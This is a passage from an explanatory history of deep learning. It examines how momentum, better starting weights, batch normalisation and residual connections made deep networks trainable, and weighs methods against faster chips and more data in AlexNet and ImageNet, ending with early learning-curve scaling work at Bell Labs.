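Here ε is the learning rate and μ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the velocity kept at each step. With μ = 0 this is plain gradient descent. If the slope stays the same, the velocity builds up to 1/(1 − μ) times the plain gradient descent step, or 100 times when μ is 0.99. If the slope keeps changing sign, the contributions mostly cancel. Momentum therefore speeds up movement in the shallow directions without making the steep ones unstable. Polyak showed that near a minimum it can divide the number of steps by the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest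 curvature. In the example with two weights the ratio is 10,000, so momentum would need about 1/100 as many steps.

Yurii Nesterov's version of momentum calculates the slope at the point where the old velocity is about to carry the weights, so it corrects a bad velocity sooner and allows a larger μ. The table gives the squared training error on three autoencoder tasks: reproducing synthetic curves, MNIST digits and faces. For each kind of momentum, it shows the error with the best μ tried.

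| Training method | Curves | MNIST | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.48 | 2.1 | 36.4 |
| Classical momentum | 0.10 | 0.77 | 8.3 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.074 | 0.73 | 7.7 |
| Hessian-free, Martens (2010) | 0.11 | 1.40 | 12.0 |
| Hessian-free, improved version | 0.058 | 0.69 | 7.5 |

The 2010 figures come from training with an added penalty on large weights, so they aren't strictly comparable. The methods also used different amounts of compute. Each momentum run made 750,000 updates, each on 200 images, for a total of 150 million images. The improved Hessian-free run on MNIST made 375,000 inner steps, each on 3,000 images, for a total of 1.1 billion. Nesterov momentum came within 0.04 of the best error on MNIST while processing about a seventh as many images as the Hessian-free run.

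Momentum worked only with suitable starting weights. Sutskever and colleagues connected each unit to 15 randomly chosen units in the layer below, so that the size of its total input didn't depend on the width of that layer. On one task this gave an error of 0.074. Doubling the scale of the starting weights raised the error only to 0.083, but halving it raised the error to 16. They concluded that earlier attempts to train deep and recurrent networks from random weights had probably failed because of poor initialisation.

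The schedule for the momentum coefficient μ also mattered. It started at 0.5, rose to 0.9 after 1,000 updates and 0.99 after about 12,000, then dropped back to 0.9 for the last 1,000. On MNIST, that final drop alone reduced the error from 1.20 to 0.73.

None of these ingredients needed a new discovery about neural networks. Researchers studied momentum in the 1990s but mostly lost interest because, in theory, it gives no lasting gain once training settles down and noise dominates. Sutskever and colleagues argued that most of the useful training in deep networks happens before that stage.

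They also trained recurrent networks without gates on tasks like those Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had designed for LSTM. One task required adding two marked numbers from a sequence of about 80 steps. The network was wrong on 39 per cent of sequences without momentum and on 0.025 per cent with strong Nesterov momentum. It had about 10,400 weights and was trained on 5 million sequences, about as many of each as the ungated networks that had failed at 100-step gaps in the 1990s. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a better training method succeeded here where a similar amount of training had failed before.

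### Starting weights for rectified units, 2015

By 2014 the leading image networks had up to about twenty layers, and training them had become difficult again. The VGG team at Oxford drew starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 and found that networks with more than eight convolutional layers had difficulty learning. They worked around this by training a shallower network first and using its weights to start the deeper one. This was similar to layer-wise pre-training but used labels throughout.

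He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, traced the fault to the variance rule. Glorot and Bengio's rule assumes that units behave like straight lines, and rectified units set about half of their inputs to zero. The average squared output is then half the variance of the total input, so each layer multiplies the variance by ½·n·Var[W], where n is the number of incoming connections. Keeping the signal steady requires

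Var[W] = 2/n

which is twice the value for a straight line. Under the older rule the typical size of the signal falls by a factor of √2 per layer, to about 1/2,000 after 22 layers and 1/33,000 after 30. The VGG choice of 0.01 was worse: in a network with ten convolutional layers, it shrank the error signal between the tenth layer and the second by a factor of about 17,000.

The correction mattered more in deeper networks. A 14-layer network misclassified 33.90 per cent of ImageNet photographs with the older rule and 33.82 per cent with the new one. A 22-layer network learned with either rule, but started learning sooner with the new one. A 30-layer network learned with the new rule but stalled completely with the older one.

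The 30-layer network still had an error of 38.56 per cent, well above the 14-layer network's, even though He and colleagues had restored the learning signal. They suspected that they had added depth in the wrong way, or that the task wasn't complex enough for extra layers to help.

### Batch normalisation, 2015

Good starting weights control the signal only at the start, and Glorot and Bengio had already seen the layers drift apart as training went on. Ioffe and Szegedy built the correction into the network so that it applies at every step. For each unit, batch normalisation takes the totals x across the small batch of examples in the current update, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then rescales the result with two learned numbers, γ and β:

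y = γ × (x − mean)/(standard deviation) + β

The learned numbers let the network undo the normalisation where that helps. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead of batch statistics, so its output for one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

Normalisation also changes how the network responds to large weights. If every weight into a unit doubles, its total and the standard deviation both double, so the output stays the same. The slopes with respect to those weights halve, which slows their growth. Higher learning rates are therefore less likely to make training unstable.

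Inception without normalisation took 31.0 million updates to reach 72.2 per cent accuracy. Normalisation alone cut this to 13.3 million. Ioffe and Szegedy then raised the learning rate fivefold and made several other changes, such as removing dropout (a technique that randomly switches units off during training), which cut the count to 2.1 million. At that learning rate, the original network's weights grew to infinity. With a thirtyfold increase instead, the normalised network needed 2.7 million updates but eventually reached a higher peak accuracy of 74.8 per cent.

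All the changes together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 15, measured in updates. Normalisation alone gave a factor of 2.3. The rest came from settings that normalisation made possible and from the other changes, and the experiment doesn't separate these two sources.

With normalisation, the sigmoid network that had stayed at chance reached 69.8 per cent accuracy. Adding either rectified units or normalisation could thus make a network trainable when it learned nothing without them. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit of normalisation to steadier inputs for each layer during training, but left its precise effect on the error signal for further study.

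### Degradation and residual connections, 2015

Normalised layers and corrected starting weights let networks with dozens of layers learn, which made it easier to study the weakness that the 30-layer network had shown. He, Zhang and colleagues, the same Microsoft team, called it degradation in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). On CIFAR-10, a plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one on both the training and test images. Overfitting couldn't explain this, because an overfitted network would do well on the training images.

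The deeper network would have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input on unchanged, but gradient descent didn't find that solution. He and colleagues proposed that a stack of layers with curved units has trouble learning to do nothing, and they changed the starting point. Each pair of layers computes a correction F(x) to its input x, and a shortcut adds the input back:

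y = F(x) + x

Layers in a residual network pass their input on unchanged when their weights are near zero, which is easy to reach, and useful layers only have to learn a small change. Measurements supported this explanation, showing that layers in residual networks produced smaller outputs than those in plain networks, and that each layer altered the signal less in deeper residual networks. Residual connections also resemble the LSTM memory cell, with depth in place of time and without the gates. Highway networks, a close relative from the same year, kept the gates.

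The shortcuts add no weights and almost no compute. The percentages below are the shares of ImageNet validation images that each network got wrong.

| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

At 34 layers, the networks with and without shortcuts have the same number of weights, train on the same images, and use the same amount of computation per image. The 3.5-point gain therefore comes entirely from the shortcuts. Few comparisons in this history separate method from scale so cleanly. At 18 layers, the residual network learned faster but ended with almost the same accuracy, so tests at that depth alone would have missed the main benefit.

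Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause of degradation, because batch normalisation kept the variance of the forward signals above zero and they checked that the gradients had healthy norms. Training three times as long didn't remove the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, and left the explanation for later work.

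With shortcuts, adding layers improved accuracy again. A 152-layer network had an error of 21.43 per cent and used 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image, compared with 19.6 billion for the 19-layer VGG network. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network needed a short warm-up at a low learning rate and then reached a test error of 6.43 per cent. A 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty and got fewer than 0.1 per cent of its training images wrong, but its test error was higher, at 7.93 per cent. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, because 19.4 million weights were probably too many for 50,000 images.

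### Several fixes for one fault

In 2006 layer-wise pre-training looked like the way to make deep networks learn. By 2010 Hessian-free optimisation had beaten it on the autoencoder problems used to test it. Sutskever and colleagues recount that in 2011 Olivier Chapelle and Dumitru Erhan also surpassed the 2006 results, training the same kind of autoencoder with plain gradient descent and Glorot and Bengio's starting weights. AlexNet learned from random starting weights in 2012, and by 2015 the leading image networks also started from random weights and learned directly from labels. Pre-training, which many researchers had thought essential, had largely disappeared from supervised vision within about six years.

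The other fixes also overlapped. Layer-wise pre-training, better-scaled weights with momentum, and batch normalisation could each get a stuck sigmoid network to start learning, and replacing the sigmoid was often enough on its own. Ordinary recurrent networks could learn some of the tasks that had seemed to need LSTM. These methods have little in common mathematically, but each improves a poor learning signal or makes better use of one. So the breakthrough probably didn't depend on any single idea. Even if Hinton's group had not developed layer-wise pre-training, other routes to the same result were only a few years away.

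This argument has limits. Layer-wise pre-training may not have caused the later fixes, but it did renew interest in deep networks, and most of the people who replaced it had worked on it. It also used unlabelled data, which better starting weights do not. Degradation was a separate problem, because it appeared in networks whose signals neither vanished nor exploded, and the other fixes didn't solve it.

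### How much compute the fixes needed

The published settings are enough to estimate the experiments' compute. For each training example, a forward pass needs one multiplication and one addition per connection, and the backward pass needs about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per connection.

| Experiment | Training examples processed | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gap of 1,000 steps | 49,000 sequences | 2 × 10¹² |
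| Layer-wise pre-training, MNIST | about a week on a PC processor | about 10¹⁵ |
| Nesterov momentum, MNIST autoencoder | 150 million images | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Improved Hessian-free, MNIST autoencoder | 1.1 billion images | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Inception, rectified units only | 1 billion images | not reported |
| Inception, batch normalisation and other changes | 67 million images | not reported |
| Rectifier starting weights, 19-layer network | 96 million images | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
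| Residual network, 34 layers | up to 154 million images | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Residual network, 152 layers | up to 154 million images | 1 × 10¹⁹ |

The pre-training figure is the roughest because it is based on an assumed rate of about one operation for every one or two processor cycles. The Hessian-free figure is based on the assumption that an inner step takes as much computation per image as a gradient, and it is probably a little low.

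The totals differ by a factor of about five million. The 19-layer network took three to four weeks on four graphics chips. The 2006 result took a week on one processor, and a computer performing 10 million operations per second would finish the LSTM run in about two days. Researchers could therefore find and check the fixes up to 2013 on modest machines, and deriving the rule for starting weights takes only a page of algebra.

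It is harder to say whether residual connections depended on scale. Experiments on CIFAR-10 with two GPUs were enough to show the degradation problem and that residual connections fixed it, so the discovery didn't strictly require ImageNet-sized runs. But it did require someone to be training networks of 30 or more layers, which made sense only after earlier fixes had made such deep networks trainable and hardware had made them practical.

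These estimates also cover only single runs, but finding a recipe takes many. For each autoencoder task, Sutskever and colleagues compared nine momentum settings and chose among six learning rates for each setting. If every combination got one run, the search on MNIST used about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, 54 times as many as the run that gave the published result.

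## How much of the breakthrough of 2010 to 2012 came from faster chips and more data?

Researchers found most of the fixes on modest machines, which suggests that a shortage of ideas held deep learning back more than slow computers did. Some of the people who found them disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, whose group produced layer-wise pre-training in 2006 and AlexNet in 2012, has repeatedly said that deep networks disappointed for some twenty years mainly because computers were slow and datasets were small.

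### The case that scale was the obstacle

In a 2012 lecture, Hinton attributed backpropagation's poor results in the 1990s to computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small. He rejected the popular explanation that backpropagation couldn't make good use of several layers. He also said that the deep networks of the time were "not sensibly initialized". Their starting weights were usually too small, so the learning signal died out as it passed back through the layers.

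Hinton later cited both data and compute. In his January 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, he listed four things that had been wrong in 1986: datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, the starting weights were badly chosen, and the units were the wrong kind. In his slides for *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, he credited the success of deep networks to a lot of data, a lot of compute and "a few technical tricks". In his Turing Award lecture (transcribed as *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*), he called the growth in compute the deciding factor.

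Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton took the same view in a new preface when a journal reprinted their 2012 paper on AlexNet, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, in 2017. They wrote that many researchers had wrongly concluded that training a deep network from random weights was too difficult, when such networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

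These are recollections by people who had since seen scale succeed, and Hinton's own diagnosis had changed. In *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, a talk from when he still recommended layer-wise pre-training, he named two obstacles, too little labelled data and the difficulty of finding good weights, and said pre-training could overcome both. His summary of the talk doesn't mention slow computers. Two of the four faults on his 2015 list also concern the recipe rather than scale.

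If compute was the main obstacle, an old training method should work once it has enough compute. Researchers could test this.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues tested whether deep networks trained by backpropagation fail altogether or just need more training time. Their networks were fully connected, with no convolution and no layer-wise pre-training. They updated the weights after every image, without momentum, while lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.000001.

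"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) increased both compute and data. A GTX 280, a graphics card made for video games, ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the computer's main processor. The training program also slightly deformed all 60,000 MNIST training images before each pass through them. It rotated, stretched and sheared the images and added elastic distortions that imitate small movements of the hand muscles, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice.

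| Units in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49 |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41 |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35 |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44 |

The best earlier results on MNIST were error rates of 0.39 and 0.40 per cent, both from more complicated methods. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their 114.5-hour run would have taken about six months without a graphics card.

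The table is weaker evidence about depth. Error rates of 0.35 and 0.44 per cent differ by nine digits out of 10,000, and chance alone would often shift counts of this size by about six. The comparison with layer-wise pre-training isn't like for like either, because Hinton's 2006 network, with an error of 1.25 per cent, learned from undeformed images, and Cireşan and colleagues reported no run without deformations. The deformations may therefore explain much of the gap.

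How plain was the method? Cireşan and colleagues drew their starting weights evenly from −0.05 to 0.05 and used a stretched version of tanh, 1.7159 × tanh(0.6666 × s), whose slope at zero is 1.14. They didn't calculate what these choices do to the signal, but the variance rule makes it easy to do so. In a layer with 1,000 inputs per unit, the signal's variance changes by a factor of

1,000 × (0.1²/12) × 1.14² ≈ 1.09

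With the usual heuristic and ordinary tanh, each layer multiplies the variance by 0.33. Over nine such layers, the variance shrinks to about 0.00005 of its original value, while with the 2010 settings it grows to about 2.2 times that value. In the network with 12.11 million weights, whose layers differ in width, the same calculation shows the error signal's variance changing by a factor of only about 2 between the last hidden layer and the first. Real signals grow less than calculated because tanh flattens away from zero.

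So Cireşan and colleagues used a good training recipe with backpropagation, which they called an "ancient algorithm". Their initial weights suited their layers partly by luck, since they used the same range for layers of every width. By the same calculation, layers of 100 units would each have lost about 90 per cent of the variance.

The stretched tanh was in use by the late 1980s, although Cireşan and colleagues credited it to LeCun's work of 1998. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) recommended initial weights with a variance of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit. That is three times the variance of the usual heuristic, and nearly the value that Glorot and Bengio derived twelve years later. A good way to initialize stretched tanh units was in print while most researchers still used a poor one. Slow computers may help explain why it didn't spread, because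 few people were training networks deep enough to need it.

The graphics card was also less essential than the six-month figure suggests. Cireşan and colleagues reported that even their largest networks got below 1 per cent error in under two hours, after 20 to 30 passes through the data. An ordinary processor, at a fortieth of the speed, would have taken about three days. With suitable starting weights, a deep, plain network could therefore learn digits well on the computers researchers already had, and the graphics card improved the result enough to set a record.

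### Later methods on the data of 1989

The opposite test is to keep the old scale and change the methods. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postcodes. The network had 9,760 parameters, and training it on 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels took three days on a Sun workstation. It misread 5.0 per cent of 2,007 test images.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt this network in March 2022 for *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size. He used plain gradient descent instead of the more elaborate 1989 algorithm. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, and the network misread 82 images, or 4.09 per cent.

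Karpathy then added later methods, keeping the network about the same size and the training set at 7,291 images:

- **A modern loss function.** The 1989 network learned to output numbers near 1 or −1 for each digit. Replacing this with the standard loss for classification removed every error on the training images but left 87 on the test images, a clear sign of overfitting.
- **A modern optimiser.** AdamW, a descendant of the Adam algorithm of 2014, cut the test errors to 72.
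- **Shifted images.** Moving the training images by up to one pixel, and training for 60 passes instead of 23, cut them to 43.
- **Dropout and rectified units.** With both of these and 80 passes, the network made 32 errors.

He also enlarged the training set to 50,000 images and trained the network with both the original recipe and the improved one. This gives all four results needed to compare the effect of better methods with the effect of more data, which few other episodes in this history provide. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network misclassified.

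| Recipe | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989, as rebuilt | 4.09 | 2.74 |
| With later methods | 1.59 | 1.25 |

Together, the methods and the data cut the error by 2.84 percentage points. If the methods change first, they account for 2.50 points and the data for 0.34. If the data change first, they account for 1.35 points and the methods for 1.49. Either way, the methods contribute more than half. The two effects overlap because both address overfitting. Shifted images and dropout help a network generalise from few examples, and a larger training set makes that help less necessary.

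Improving the methods also took less compute than adding data. With 80 passes through 7,291 images, the improved recipe processed about 3.5 times as many images as the original run. The old recipe with more data took 100 passes through 50,000 images, about 30 times as many. On the 1989 workstation, that would have taken roughly three months, compared with three days for the original run.

The result overstates the contribution of better methods for two reasons. Karpathy appears to have judged every change by its score on the same 2,007 test images, so he may have fitted some choices to them. He also knew which methods to try, while a researcher in 1989 would have had to find them. At three days per run, a single workstation could complete about 120 experiments a year, which the laptop could complete in three hours. Faster chips can speed up the search for methods even when the methods need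 little compute.

The rebuilt network also doesn't test the fixes for depth, because it was a small convolutional network of the kind that already trained well in the 1980s. Replacing tanh with rectified units alone brought no substantial gain, and Karpathy noted that residual connections and normalisation layers matter only in much larger models. He ran out of easy improvements and thought that further large gains would have required a bigger network and hence a bigger computer. So dropout and shifted images would have been useful at the scale of 1989, but several of the methods that made very deep networks trainable would have been nearly worthless.

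### How ImageNet came about

AlexNet combined better methods, faster chips and more data, and the data came from people who were hardly thinking about neural networks. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* traces the dataset, ImageNet, to Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had built a collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories during her doctorate. She had noticed that algorithms did better with larger and more varied data. At Princeton in 2007, she began building a collection meant to cover every kind of object people commonly encounter. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

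Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Her team then searched the web for candidate pictures and had people check them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that hired undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do this. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut the time to two years, with three people looking at each image.

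In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to collect 500 to 1,000 clean images for most of WordNet's 80,000 concepts. They reported having 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories so far. The collection eventually reached about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

From 2010, an annual contest used a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists entrants from more than fifty institutions over the contest's first five years. The usual score was the top-5 error, the percentage of test images for which the right label is not among a system's five best guesses.

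More data alone did little to improve the older methods. Support vector machines, which learn only a single layer of weights on top of fixed features, won the 2010 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 28.2 per cent. The 2011 winner also used them and did barely better. In 2012 the second-best team still had an error of 26.2 per cent. Several strong research groups had the same 1.2 million images for three years, and their errors stayed above 25 per cent.

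### What went into AlexNet

AlexNet won the 2012 contest with an error of 15.3 per cent. It had 60 million parameters in five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional network that LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 parameters in seven layers, and Understanding AI calls the differences in design between the two networks small. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, with 90 passes through the 1.2 million images.

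The 1989 network needed about 64,000 multiply-adds per image and processed about 168,000 images during training, for a total of about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a textbook chapter, puts AlexNet at about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about ten million times as much. AlexNet's two graphics cards also completed about five million times as many operations per second as the Sun workstation used in 1989, which agrees with Hinton's later claim that computers had been millions of times too slow. ImageNet had 165 times as many training images as the 1989 dataset, which agrees with his earlier "hundreds". Each image also contained about 590 times as many numbers.

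But this comparison measures how much scale grew, not how much of that growth AlexNet needed. Krizhevsky and colleagues provided more direct evidence by changing parts of the network and measuring the effect. The table gives the reduction in error in percentage points. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's best guess is wrong.

| Feature | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
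| About twice as many feature detectors, spread over two cards | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging the guesses for ten crops of each image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Normalising each unit's output by its neighbours' outputs | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random changes of colour and brightness in training | over 1 | not reported |
| Overlapping pooling (a way of summarising nearby outputs) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) reported that removing any of the middle convolutional layers raised the top-1 error by about 2 percentage points, although each held no more than 1 per cent of the parameters. Depth therefore mattered beyond the number of weights it added.

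None of these changes explains much of the lead. On the 2010 test images, AlexNet's top-5 error was 17.0 per cent, compared with 25.7 per cent for the best published alternative. The largest effect in the table is 1.3 points of that 8.7-point gap. The two features the network depended on most, rectified units and dropout, aren't in the table because Krizhevsky and colleagues didn't report the final error without them.

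Rectified units mainly sped up training. A small four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 25 per cent training error six times as fast with rectified units as with tanh units, with the learning rate chosen separately for each. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked rectified units as the most important feature of their design and wrote that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks without them.

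Dropout made up for a shortage of data. Each label, one of 1,000, supplies about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits to determine 60 million parameters. With so little data per parameter, a network can memorise its training images. During training, dropout sets the output of each unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half, independently for every image. Because any other unit may be set to zero, each unit has to learn features that are useful in many combinations.

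Hinton's 2015 slides explain dropout as a way to average many networks with little computation. A layer with H units has 2^H patterns of active units. Each pattern gives a different network, and all of these networks share weights. During training, the computer samples a few of them. After training, it uses all the units and halves their outgoing weights. With one hidden layer, this gives exactly the geometric mean of the predictions of all 2^H networks. With more layers, it gives a good approximation of that mean.

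Without dropout, AlexNet overfitted substantially. Dropout about doubled the number of training steps needed, so it in effect used extra compute to make up for limited data. Krizhevsky and colleagues did the same by training on random 224 × 224 patches of each 256 × 256 image and on their mirror images. This multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048, though the new examples were very similar to one another. Without these patches, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network.

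The contest results also give an idea of how much still more data would have helped. A single network trained on the contest's images had a top-5 error of 18.2 per cent. A similar network with one more layer, trained first on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images, had an error of 16.6 per cent. Training on twelve times as many images therefore reduced the error by at most about 1.6 points, while averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images reduced it by 1.8. The winning entry, with an error of 15.3 per cent, averaged seven networks, two of which were trained first on the larger collection.

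AlexNet's lead over the runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet contest didn't come from having more data, since a single network trained on the contest's shared images was already 8 percentage points ahead. The 1.2 million images were still necessary, because a network of this size overfitted even with that many. In the epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton called Fei-Fei Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient", though it did little for the other methods in the contest.

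After 2012 the winning error kept falling while the contest's training set stayed about the same size. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning errors of 6.7 per cent in 2014, 3.57 per cent in 2015 and 2.25 per cent in 2017, compared with about 5 per cent for a trained human. Better methods and more compute produced those gains.

The 2012 recipe was not especially refined either. Krizhevsky and colleagues drew their starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the same choice later left the VGG team unable to train its deeper networks directly. Chintala (2014) found that better starting weights made AlexNet's normalisation step unnecessary, with no rise in error, and that several networks of similar size then needed far fewer passes through the data. Better starting weights were easily available in 2012 and would have saved compute.

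### How much time the graphics cards saved

Researchers began running neural networks on graphics cards several years before AlexNet. A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains hundreds of small processors that apply the same simple operation to many numbers at once. Game makers needed this to draw images quickly. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be divided among the processors in the same way.

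Until 2007, programmers had to write such calculations as drawing operations. Cireşan and colleagues cite two-layer and convolutional networks that researchers had run this way by 2005, with fairly modest gains in speed. Then the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a system for writing general programs that run on its GPUs. In 2009 Hinton's group used GPUs and CUDA to train a network to recognise speech sounds. It got 23.0 per cent of the sounds wrong, against 24.4 per cent for the best earlier system, although it also relied on layer-wise pre-training.

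Estimates of how much the GPUs sped up AlexNet vary widely. Dive into Deep Learning lists each GTX 580 at about 1.6 trillion operations per second and a four-core processor of the time at about 0.2 trillion, so two cards were about 16 times as fast on paper. Cireşan and colleagues measured a speedup of 40 times with one older card, and Understanding AI says AlexNet's cards were hundreds of times faster. Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the processor programs used for comparison. A processor's speed depends heavily on whether the program uses all its cores and its instructions for handling several numbers at once.

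The factor of 16, the lowest of these, gives the processor every advantage. Suppose also that the sixfold gain from rectified units on the small CIFAR-10 network applies to AlexNet. The rough training times would then be:

| Hardware | Rectified units | Tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Two GTX 580 cards | 5 to 6 days | 5 weeks |
| Four-core processor | 3 months | 18 months |

On these assumptions, the chips saved more time than the units did, but either change alone would have left the project slow. A research group could in principle wait three months for one run, but it could hardly do so for every learning rate, layer size and failed idea on the way to the final design. With tanh units on the two cards, each run would have taken about five weeks.

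This table multiplies the two factors. Methods and chips contributed independently to the time taken to fit the training images, which is what the CIFAR-10 experiment measured, but this is little evidence about accuracy. Nobody reported what a tanh network would have scored on ImageNet if trained for as long as it needed.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. On this view, hardware held deep networks back for about three decades. Researchers had invented backpropagation by the 1970s and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices because they were idle much of the time while data travelled from memory.

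Companies and laboratories built specialised chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but they were expensive to develop and had no consumer market to pay for the next version. Ordinary processors also improved so quickly that any advantage soon disappeared. Video games later created a consumer market for GPUs, and Hooker calls their reuse for deep learning a "hardware fluke". In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

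Software was part of the lottery too. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. That probably affected which ideas attracted students as well as which ones ran quickly. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes AlexNet as the helpful side of the lottery, in which effort concentrates on whatever current hardware makes practical, and warns that hardware built around transformers could hold back competing approaches.

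Hooker goes too far when she writes that it wasn't possible to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors. Hinton and colleagues trained one in a week on such a processor in 2006, and LeCun's convolutional networks were reading digits in 1989. Her list of ingredients that were ready early also leaves out rectified units, well-scaled starting weights and dropout. Faster hardware alone was not enough, since in 2010 networks with sigmoid units and the usual starting weights failed even after training on 50 million images from an unlimited supply.

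Hooker's argument is stronger as an explanation of what people chose to work on. Anyone could have derived the variance rule in 1990, but there was little reason to, because few people had the computing power to train networks large enough for it to matter. Hooker herself notes that it is hard to establish whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

The dates suggest that better training methods arrived after the chips and the data. By the end of 2009, CUDA was about three years old, ImageNet was public, and Hinton's group was already training speech networks on GPUs. Yet no one entered a deep network in the first two ImageNet contests. Hinton's group developed rectified units and dropout between 2010 and 2012, and AlexNet used both. These methods came only a couple of years after the chips and the data, which had taken decades. The delay may also mean only that few groups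 had the skill or interest to write the software. Cireşan's group had fast convolutional networks running on GPUs by 2011, and if it had entered one in that year's contest, the result would have shown how much the newer methods helped.

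## Did anyone foresee, before scaling laws, that scale would pay?

Several people expected scale to help, and some of them measured its effect. By 1993 researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs were fitting power laws to the errors of neural networks. In 1998 a roboticist used the price of hardware to forecast when machines would reach human level, and in 2001 two Microsoft researchers found that every method they tried kept improving as they increased the amount of text a thousandfold. Large investments didn't follow until about 2020. Most of the early work measured how error falls as data grows on a single task, whereas an investor would have wanted to know what a bigger computer could do.

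### Learning curves at Bell Labs, 1993

In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues had 60,000 handwritten digits, and training one new network on all of them took three weeks, so they couldn't try every candidate. They warned against training each candidate on 10,000 digits and keeping the best, because error curves can cross. In their illustration, the classifier that is best at 10,000 examples does worse than a rival once there are more than 15,000.

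They proposed fitting each candidate's curve and extending it. With l training examples, they modelled the two errors as

E_test = a + b/l^α

E_train = a − c/l^β

A network with few examples can nearly memorise them, so its training error is low and its test error is high. As l grows, both errors approach a, the error this particular network would make with unlimited data. For convenience they assumed that α = β and b = c, which gives

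E_test + E_train = 2a

E_test − E_train = 2b/l^α

On a graph with logarithmic scales, both are straight lines, and the line for the sum is flat. The method was to measure both errors at a few moderate sizes, draw the lines, read off a, b and α, and extend the lines to the size of the full collection.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network trained on 2,500 examples gets 10 per cent of test digits and 2 per cent of training digits wrong, and that with 10,000 examples it gets 8 per cent of test digits and 4 per cent of training digits wrong. The two error rates add up to 12 per cent both times, so a is half of that, 6 per cent. The gap between them halves from 8 points to 4 when the data quadruple, so α is ½. At 40,000 examples the gap should halve again to 2 points, which gives a predicted test error of 7 per cent without training a network on that many examples.

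Their practical example was a version of LeNet, LeCun's digit-reading network, with extra feature maps. After training it on 12,000 digits, they could see that it would beat the original, but not by how much. They used three measured points to predict that its error at 60,000 digits would be less than half the original's. They then spent the three weeks training it on 60,000 digits, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

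This was a scaling law, and it was used as companies later used such laws, to decide whether an expensive run was worth starting. Unlike the later laws, it kept the network the same size while the data grew, so the curve flattened out at a. A manager who read the formula literally would have concluded that investing in more data was worthwhile only up to a point. Cortes and colleagues also extrapolated only to the amount of data they already had, a factor of five in the LeNet case.

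### The bet of 1995

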